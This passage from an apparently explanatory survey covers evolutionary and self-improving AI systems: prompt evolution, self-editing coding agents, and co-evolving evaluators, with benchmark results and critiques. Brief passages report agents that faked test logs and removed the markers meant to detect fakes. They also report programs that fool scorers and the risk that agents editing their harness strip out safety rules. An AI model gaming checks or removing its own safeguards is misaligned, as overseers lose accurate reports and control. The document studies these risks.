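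The model that writes the edits has improved as well. Google Cloud changed the service's default model three times between June and October 2026, ending with Gemini 4 Argon on 26 October. Anyone who starts a run with the default settings now gets better mutations than in the spring, even if the evaluator and selection rules are unchanged. The same evaluator may therefore have become easier to fool, and nothing in the loop would prompt its owner to check.

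### How much comes from people, and how much from evolution

The people who set up a search strongly influence what it finds. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. Without hints, it found only rather large sets. After they told it that a much smaller size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it eventually found several sets of that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each problem and closed loopholes in the scoring between experiments.

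OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, has made the same kind of search cheap. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used it to fill grids with as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns crossing in nine 1s. They determined the maximum for three grid sizes (116 ones for an 11 × 21 grid, for example) and set lower bounds for 41 more, at a cost of $15 to $30 each. The search matched the known maximum on four of seven grid sizes that mathematicians had already solved.

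Bhan and colleagues examined the seven programs that had produced the best possible grids and found that two did little more than print a stored grid. This was acceptable because the goal was a grid, which anyone can check. If the goal had been a general method for building grids, these two programs would have been exploits. Georgiev and colleagues dealt with this problem in some experiments by scoring each program on many problem sizes at once, which rewards a rule that works for all of them.

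It is less clear how much evolution adds over asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. Researchers usually compare the two methods using the same number of programs, but Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that this is unfair because an evolutionary prompt also includes the parent's code and part of the archive. In their runs, each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, against 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent one. They tested three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks, giving both methods the same number of tokens and removing programs that fooled the scorer. Evolution narrowly lost one of the 15 comparisons and won 11 by 5% or less. It won the other three, all on the same geometry problem, by 23 to 28%.

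The evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison stopped, so their advantage might have grown in a longer run. But on four of the five tasks, most of the performance came from the model's ability to write a good program from scratch. How much evolution helps seems to depend on whether repeatedly improving the same program improves results on the task.

### Evolving prompts

The same loop can evolve a language model's prompts. Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Promptbreeder in 2023. It evolves the task prompts that the model follows to answer questions, together with the mutation prompts that the model follows to rewrite those task prompts.

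Suppose the task prompt is "Work through the problem in steps" and the mutation prompt is "Make this instruction more specific". The model combines them and might produce "List the quantities you know, then work through the problem in steps". Promptbreeder repeatedly picks two members of the population, scores their task prompts on a batch of training questions, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Sometimes it also asks the model to improve the mutation prompt.

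A good mutation prompt survives without being scored directly, because it tends to produce good task prompts. A suitable step size survives in the same way in an evolution strategy that stores it inside each variant. Promptbreeder therefore improves part of its own method of improvement, but the model's weights, the scoring and the contest between pairs stay fixed. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, its best prompt raised a Google model's accuracy to 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for the best prompt from an earlier automatic method.

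Promptbreeder's mutations make little use of information about why a prompt failed. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues released in 2025, gives the model a record of a system's run with the prompt, including error messages and comments from the evaluator. The model then diagnoses the problem and rewrites the prompt. GEPA also chooses parents differently. In a test of three prompts on four questions, prompt A might get the first three right, B the second and third, and C only the fourth. C has the worst average, but GEPA keeps it because only C answers the fourth question correctly. It drops B because A does at least as well on every question. It then picks A as the parent three times in four and C once in four.

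In its developers' tests, GEPA did better on average than the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. According to SkyDiscover, a project that builds tools for this kind of search, people have since used GEPA to develop reusable skills for agents and to improve the agents' structure.

### ASI-Evolve

AlphaEvolve contributed to Gemini by speeding up an existing calculation. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary search to the design of AI models' architectures, training data and learning algorithms.

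Each round of ASI-Evolve has four stages. The system first retrieves some earlier experiments and related notes from a "cognition base", a library of ideas and known pitfalls drawn largely from human research. A language model called the Researcher then writes a new program and explains the idea behind it. Next, the Engineer component runs the experiment and calculates a score. Finally, an Analyzer reads the full logs and writes a short report, which can suggest why a variant scored badly. The database stores this report for later rounds.

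Testing a new architecture means training a model with it, so the researchers worked in stages. They tried ideas on models with about 20 million weights, retested the promising ones at 340 million, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The table compares the best results with the starting points. The architecture baseline is DeltaNet, a human-designed model that processes long texts using fewer computing resources than standard models.

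| What the search changed | Test | Baseline | Best evolved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Average of 14 accuracy tests | 51.04 | 52.01 |
| Training data | Average of 18 tests | 40.17 | 44.13 |
| Learning algorithm | AMC mathematics problems | 67.5 | 80.0 |
| Learning algorithm | AIME 2024 mathematics problems | 20.0 | 31.67 |
| Learning algorithm | OlympiadBench | 45.92 | 50.96 |

In 1,773 rounds, ASI-Evolve found 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet at the 340-million stage. The best of the five large models beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. But its lead was 1.52 points on the kinds of test that had guided the search and only 0.25 on six held-out tests. Another of the five led by 0.66 on the held-out tests, and one fell slightly behind DeltaNet.

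To improve training data, the system evolved rules for cleaning web text, such as removing stray formatting and duplicates. A language model scored each set of rules on 50 before-and-after examples, and the researchers then trained a model with 3 billion weights on the cleaned text. Nearly nine-tenths of the average gain across 18 tests came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on the original data had scored close to chance. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the new model learning to handle the format. Scores on six of the 18 tests fell, by up to 3.1 points.

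The search for learning algorithms started from GRPO. In 300 rounds it produced ten algorithms that outperformed GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three of these still did so across all the tested subjects on a 14-billion-parameter model. One compares each answer with every other answer in its group, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average. The gains are large in percentage terms but were measured on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a rise of 11.67 points is an average of three and a half more correct answers.

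People still did much of the intellectual work. They chose the three problems, the baselines and the evaluators, and filled the cognition base for the architecture search with about 150 entries from 100 papers. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of all the architectures to ideas in the cognition base and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed 10.1% as new. Among the 105 successful designs, they traced 44.8% to the system's own experiments and classed 6.6% as new. Lead author Weixian Xu said in an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that humans always propose the purpose of the experiment and the core ideas.

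The small models that ASI-Evolve trained were also separate from the language model that wrote the proposals. The gains could improve later proposals only if developers trained a much larger model with the new components and then used it as the Researcher.

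## Agents that evolve their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that modify themselves, unlike AlphaEvolve, where the programs being improved do not help write the next proposal. A parent agent produces a child by editing the Python code of its own harness. Because that edit is itself a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

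### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, the agent runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The search program draws a parent from the archive.
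2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent treats the request as an ordinary coding task and carries it out on its own code, which produces the child.
4. The evaluator gives the child 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and a child that passes gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it gets another 140.
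5. The search program stores the child and its score if the child runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. It discards the others.

In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code. One useful change was an editing tool that shows selected lines and replaces a single piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Other changes made the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt.

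Step 2 also gives o1 the hidden tests that decide whether a repair is correct, so answers could leak into a child's code. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for improvements that would help with any project, and they found no memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes.

The editable scope is the agent's whole harness. The following parts stay fixed:

- the weights of the language models;
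- the diagnosis in step 2;
- the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive;
- the benchmark and its scoring;
- the sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits in which the agents run.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the fixed diagnosis a bottleneck because an agent can get better at carrying out requests but not at deciding what to request.

### Choosing a parent

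The search favours agents with high scores and few children. If agent i solves a fraction αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ children that can still edit code, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and its chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply as the score passes 50%. The second halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a fifth after four. Here is the calculation for an archive of three invented agents:

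| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 17% |

B is the most likely parent even though A scores higher, because the search has already used A as a parent four times. If none of the three had children, their chances would be 61%, 33% and 6%. An agent's chance of being chosen falls to zero only if it solves every task.

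### Results, ablations and cost

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The search had used only 50 of the Polyglot exercises, and the same agent scored 38.0% on those. The starting agent scored 14.0% on them, so they were no easier for it than the full set. Part of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% probably comes from choosing the agent that happened to do best on those 50 exercises. The SWE-bench result may be inflated in the same way, because the tasks used to measure it also guided the search.

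Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved on the subsets used in the searches.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

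When the starting agent made every edit, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when agents edited themselves. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require self-editing. Letting the editor evolve was associated with another 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, where 10 points is five exercises out of 50.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. The comparison therefore matches the number of iterations but not the spending. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is reasonable evidence that the Polyglot result was not luck, but it doesn't show how much the SWE-bench result would vary between runs.

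Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the harness evolved on SWE-bench scored 33.0%, against 23.0% for the starting harness. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% against 19.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini had a much smaller advantage over the starting harness when run with other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about three exercises in each case.

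Improvements also transferred unevenly between the benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the starting score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Another search, which used only Python exercises, produced an agent that did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

### Why lower-scoring ancestors mattered

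The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A search that always continued from the highest scorer would have abandoned both. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes such a system. It ranks agents by a mixture of benchmark score, running time and cost, and the best one makes the next edit. The variant in the second row of the table above imitates this rule and scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench.

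A change that lowers an agent's score at first can still be useful later. A new editing tool, for instance, might confuse the agent until a later edit adds instructions to the prompt. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, reports that features from some weaker ancestors led to large gains in their descendants.

Measurement error is another reason to keep lower-scoring agents. For an agent that solves about 40% of tasks, a test of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a child can score below its parent without being any worse. An archive lets the search return to such a child. Without an archive, a single bad edit affects every later agent, which may be why the version without one gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

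### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine still treats a high score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on completed searches by comparing the score used to select each agent with the best score that any of its descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would mean that the selection score predicts the descendants' best score perfectly, and 0 that it is no help. The correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for the system that always picks the best agent.

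These results weaken the assumption that coding ability and the ability to self-improve go together. They don't refute it, because noisy scores would lower the correlation even if the two abilities were the same.

The remedy is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up the test results of the whole clade:

clade score = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

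Suppose agent P passed 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children passed 4 of 20 and 6 of 20. Agent Q passed 24 of 60, and its children passed 14 of 20 and 12 of 20. P's own score is higher, 50% against 40%, but its clade passed 40 of 100 tasks while Q's passed 50 of 100, so the search favours Q.

It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's clade score. The distribution narrows as the clade attempts more tasks. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, so a little-tested agent can be chosen even if its clade score isn't the highest. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

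After every test, the search also decides whether to test an existing agent on one more task or create a new agent. It creates one when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. A child that fails its first few tasks therefore doesn't use up a full set of tests, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine it could.

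To test the clade score as a predictor, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when they gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, it was 0.51 on SWE-bench and 0.87 on Polyglot, so the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller.

Next, they gave three systems the same starting agent, the same language models and up to 800 tests on each benchmark. Processor time is in hours.

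| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench time | Polyglot score | Polyglot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Always picks the best agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. Its time saving is much clearer, although part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

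A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness running on the same model.

The gains carried over less well in a later comparison. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, evolved agents on 60 Polyglot exercises with a newer model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, but its agent scored 13.3% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the starting agent had scored 16.7%. Besides single failures, their own system shows the editor one agent's records on two tasks, or the records of two agents from different lineages on the same task. With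 the same number of edits and tests, it reached 93.2% on the Polyglot exercises and 26.7% on the SWE-bench Pro subset. Liu and colleagues caution that cost limited how many independent searches they could run, so it is unclear how much of this difference would recur.

### One harness for many kinds of task

An agent evolved only on coding tasks may pick up habits that suit only coding. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, evolved a single harness on five benchmarks covering terminal work, simulated phone apps, financial documents, banking conversations and software repair. The harness started with 49 lines of code. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new tasks from each benchmark, then read the complete records and scores and edited its own harness. The same frozen model attempted the tasks and made the edits. It could change any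 part of the harness, but could add at most 500 lines in the first round, a limit that fell to 100 by the last.

Selection in Xu's system is very weak. The system keeps no archive and never compares the scores of the old and new versions. A new version replaces the old one if it runs and passes a few formal checks, so the scores influence the search only through the model that reads them.

The table gives average scores on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks. The human-designed harness is OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Code for the GLM models.

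| Model | Starting harness | Human-designed harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 |

For the first two models, five rounds of self-editing matched the work of professional engineers, and each search cost $203 to $650. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the average of three searches, whose results differed very little. The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash is too small to distinguish from chance.

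The harness for GPT-5.6 Luna got worse because of an early mistake. In the first round, the model added code that deletes old messages when a conversation grows too long. The code sometimes deleted the user's request, and the agent then kept searching for the lost information. The model mistook these long runs for pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Comparing scores between versions might have caught the problem.

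GPT-5.6 Sol's harness also did well on five benchmarks that were not used in its evolution, averaging 70.9, compared with 58.5 for the starting harness and 71.2 for Codex. Most of the gain over the starting harness came from one benchmark, where the starting harness often crashed because search results were too long for the model. Cutting the results short raised the score from 34 to 90. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

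Xu warns that an agent free to edit its harness may remove safety restrictions written into it. For example, the starting harness's instruction never to cheat is in the same file as the code that the agent may rewrite. Xu therefore repeated the rule in every task description, where the agent could not edit it, and kept the sandbox, the network limits and the checks for cheating outside the editable scope. Xu recommends that anyone deploying such a harness keep safeguards outside it and review the evolved code before deployment.

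### Better agents and better improvers

These searches produced better agents without a person writing the edits, and some of the gains carried over to new models and tasks. It is harder to tell whether the agents also became better at improving agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a direct test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. An early and a late version of the improver get the same starting system and budget, and their results are compared. They examined 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure and found that only four had made this comparison.

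The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor provides related but weaker evidence. The two searches started from the same agent, but their archives soon differed, and the full system cost more than twice as much to run. The full system's advantage on SWE-bench is consistent with better editing, but better parent agents or more testing could also explain part of it.

All these experiments also left the language model frozen. Newer models have since raised scores by more than the original search did. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 2026 model solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks before its harness had evolved, compared with 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine with a 2024 model. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work, so their results don't show what would happen if an improved agent trained its own successor, or whether any caution or honesty trained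 into the weights would survive if the search could change those too.

The fixed benchmarks tested little besides whether agents completed tasks, so an agent could become harder to understand or less truthful about its work without losing points. Sakana AI reports that some agents faked test logs or removed the markers meant to detect such fakes. Because the coding scores did not measure malicious behaviour, Zhang and colleagues had to look for it by reviewing the agents and their code changes, and they found no sign of it.

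## Evolving the improvement procedure and the evaluator

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a better agent is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding but not for most other work, since an agent that learns to write better poetry has not become better at rewriting its own code. The system is also limited by its diagnosis step, which is fixed. Adding another program to improve that step doesn't remove the limit, because the new program is then fixed instead.

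### Task and improvement code in one program

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues combine a "task agent" and a "meta agent" in a single editable Python program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent reads earlier results and edits the program, including its own code. Both start out very simple. The task agent makes one call to a language model. The meta agent receives an instruction to modify any part of the code, the location of past results, and the number of iterations left.

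An edit to the task agent might add a checklist for judging research papers, while an edit to the meta agent might add a routine that tabulates past scores before the meta agent proposes the next change. This routine doesn't improve the score of the agent that has it, so it spreads only if that agent's descendants score well. Good mutation prompts spread the same way in Promptbreeder.

The following parts stay outside the editable scope:

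- the evaluator and the task data;
- the language model's weights;
- the number of iterations;
- the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment.

Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

Each method was run five times, and the reported results are medians. The main search ran for 100 iterations and optimised agents for two tasks together: predicting whether a leading AI conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the robot on walking forward, while the held-out test scored it on raising its torso as high as possible, which requires jumping.

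| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much the agent learned about judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. One later variant accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so about 0.5 is a fairer baseline. A published, human-designed reviewer scored 0.630. The system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task. The stronger result is that the system worked without hand adaptation, whereas the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0.0 on both tasks.

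### Does the improvement code transfer?

To test whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 iterations to produce better task agents, and measured the gain on held-out problems. They moved the task agents' code and the meta agents' code separately to see which one mattered.

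| Code moved from the earlier searches | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task code only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Improvement code only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

This is more direct evidence of better improvers than the Darwin Gödel Machine provided, because the old and new meta agents edited the same starting task agent for the same number of iterations. The evolved meta agents had acquired the useful habits of logging scores across generations and keeping notes on what had gone wrong. One meta agent noted that an attempt to make a harsh reviewer fairer had left the reviewer accepting 94% of papers.

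But the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format. An improver gains nothing until it reads the error and fixes the format, which raises the score a great deal at once. Part of the 0.620 may therefore measure whether the meta agent had learned to look at past results. In a longer comparison, where the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred agents reached 0.640 after 200 iterations and the original starting agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred code clearly sped up the early search, but there is little evidence that it led to a better final grader.

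In the side experiment, agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, they produced some version of a classic method that adds a bonus for agents with few children. The average score over paper review and robot design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the evolved rules and 0.532 with the hand-written rule, but none of these differences was significant. Making this rule editable is also risky. The newest agent chose the next parents, so a rule that favoured its own lineage could have spread regardless of how that lineage scored. The evolved rules that Zhang and colleagues describe were all conventional.

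They held the tasks, evaluators and language models fixed, and they say the experiments do not yet show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They counted iterations rather than computation, so an evolved agent could use more model calls than its ancestors. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they suggest may be due to the fixed tasks and evaluation.

### Why a fixed evaluator becomes a ceiling

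A search can't select for a difference that its evaluator doesn't detect. Suppose a reviewer accepts any paper with a coherent argument and a table of results. At first only some writers meet this standard, so selection improves the group. Once they all meet it, they get the same score and the search has no basis for choosing between them, however much their papers differ in quality.

In an experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the evolved writer's papers. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system that trains a model to answer questions against a judge. When the judge was frozen, progress stopped once its rewards no longer separated good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues make a stronger, general claim that every such loop substitutes some signal for human judgement,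 and that the quality of this signal limits how far the loop can improve.

Writing a harder test each time is slow, and for work such as scientific writing it may not be possible to write a test at all. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore evolves the evaluator along with the agents. The "Red Queen" in its name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors are adapting too.

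### Replacing the evaluator

The system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, which chooses parents by the results of their descendants. Each variant contains task agents, evaluators and a meta agent that can edit all of them. The evaluator changes in four steps:

1. **Freeze.** One evaluator scores all the agents for a whole epoch, the interval between two checkpoints, so their scores are comparable.
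2. **Test challengers.** The search also breeds new evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. The anchor for paper review is 100 papers with real conference decisions, and for proof grading it is 100 proofs with human grades.
3. **Promote cautiously.** At the checkpoint, a challenger takes over only if a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's.
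4. **Erase.** The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and their work, and re-scores them only when the search returns to them.

The pessimistic estimate for an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones is

cautious score = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the results, and it narrows as results accumulate. An evaluator that got 40 of 50 examples right scores about 0.69. A challenger that got 9 of 10 right scores about 0.64 and is not promoted, despite its higher raw accuracy. If it maintained that accuracy over 50 examples, it would score about 0.80 and be promoted.

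Erasing old scores matters because they come from a different standard. When Iacob and colleagues left them in place, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. Erasure requires many repeated evaluations, so each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, which limits the total re-scoring to about twice the number of evaluations in the run.

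### Gains in paper writing and weaker results in proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their writers with a writer from a similar search that kept its evaluator frozen. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers judged them. The table gives the percentage accepted.

| Reviewer | Frozen-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
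| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the frozen-evaluator search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The gain remains when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with averages of 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%. However, acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer, so at least some of these reviewers are poor guides to quality. No person judged the papers. Several of the edits that produced the best writer concerned formatting or made the papers longer, which a reviewer might reward even if the research was no better. The baseline may also have been weak. The set-up suggests that its frozen evaluator was Sakana AI's reviewer, which accepted so few papers that the search would have had little to select on.

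The results for proofs are less favourable. Three automated graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems out of 7.

| Prover | Average mark | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 55.0% |
| Frozen-evaluator search | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen prover, best all-round agent | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen prover, longer search | 4.33 | 48.3% |

The standard errors of the average marks are about 0.4, so the 0.26 lead over the hand-built system could easily be due to chance. The lead also disappears without the grader that evolved alongside the prover: the prover then averages 4.03, against 4.08 for the hand-built system. In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues say that the wins in proof writing are narrow and came only in longer searches.

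### How agent and evaluator can drift together

When the system being scored and its evaluator can both change, a rising score may mean that the work has improved or that the standard has changed. For example, a writer's papers might become more confident in tone while a reviewer comes to treat confidence as a sign of rigour. The writer's acceptance rate would rise, and selection would then favour still more confident papers. Nothing in the exchange between writer and reviewer would reveal the mistake. The blog post describes this danger as trading a ceiling for a system with "no floor".

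Shared code could make such agreement more likely. In the two coding experiments, 83% and 90% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and its reviewer both used. Iacob and colleagues present this as efficient because one edit can improve both roles, but a shared edit could also give both the same blind spot.

The proof results contain a possible sign of drift. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the hand-built system's proofs. For the best Red Queen prover, two of them gave full marks to 8 and 9 proofs out of 20 (40% and 45%), while the grader from its own search gave full marks to 12 (60%). That grader agreed best with human marks on examples like those in the anchor, so it may have recognised good proofs that the others missed. The prover may equally have learned to produce proofs that this grader scores highly. Only human marking of those proofs could show which explanation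 is right, and Iacob and colleagues used automated graders throughout.

### What known answers can and cannot prevent

The anchor is the main protection against drift, because the agents' work can't change its answers. If the cautious scores are accurate enough, each new evaluator performs at least about as well on the anchor as the one it replaces. In the hypothetical confident-writer case, a reviewer that scored papers higher for sounding confident would lose points on any anchor papers that were bad but confidently written.

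That protection covers only mistakes that the anchor can expose. Suppose people wrote all of the anchor's papers, and none uses a persuasive trick that the evolved writer has discovered. A challenger that is slightly better on those papers but much easier to fool with the trick would be promoted. The anchor's results also decide which evaluators survive, so it is not a held-out test, and repeated selection can favour evaluators that happen to suit its examples. Iacob and colleagues do keep a separate test set of 100 papers for the final comparison. Their best reviewer was right on 84% of them, while the frozen-evaluator search produced one that was right on 88%.

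Their experiment with DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, is the clearest check on the anchor because tests show which of the coder's patches work. The search promoted seven reviewers beyond the starting one, and the first six each accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing patches they saw. One of the six had raised the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36, yet it accepted working and failing patches at the same rate, 92%. The final reviewer scored 0.48 on the anchor and was much better at rejecting bad work. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewers. It also accepted only 47% of the working ones, down from 89%.

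A higher anchor score did eventually bring better judgement during the search, but a substantial earlier rise brought no improvement. In the main coding result, the evolved coder solved 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the frozen-evaluator search, a difference of two tasks. The search produced the evolved coder after three replacements, while its reviewers were still accepting nearly everything. Their verdicts can therefore have contributed little to the coder's lead, although their written comments might have helped.

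One way to extend the anchor is to add the evaluator's own mistakes to it. The reviewer from the frozen-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. After replacing a reviewer, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The cautious score then combined three accuracies:

Q = ½ × (good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (collected AI papers rejected)

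The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the evolved writers, with 80% accuracy on human papers. Its acceptance rates no longer favoured AI writing, but this doesn't show that it accepted the right AI papers. Some of the collected papers may have deserved acceptance. The reviewer was also too strict with human papers, since conferences had accepted half of those in the test.

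Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor confines them to the distinctions already in it. When agents start producing work unlike anything in the anchor, developers can either hold the evaluator to examples that are becoming less relevant or add new objectives for which nobody has known answers. *VeriEvolve* (2026) finds that other systems with changing evaluators also rely on an external benchmark, a formal proof checker, known answers or human judgement.

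### One model as worker, improver and judge

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes MASS, a method that uses no known answers inside its loop. One language model with 27 billion weights solves research tasks, proposes better ways of organising the work, and judges the results.

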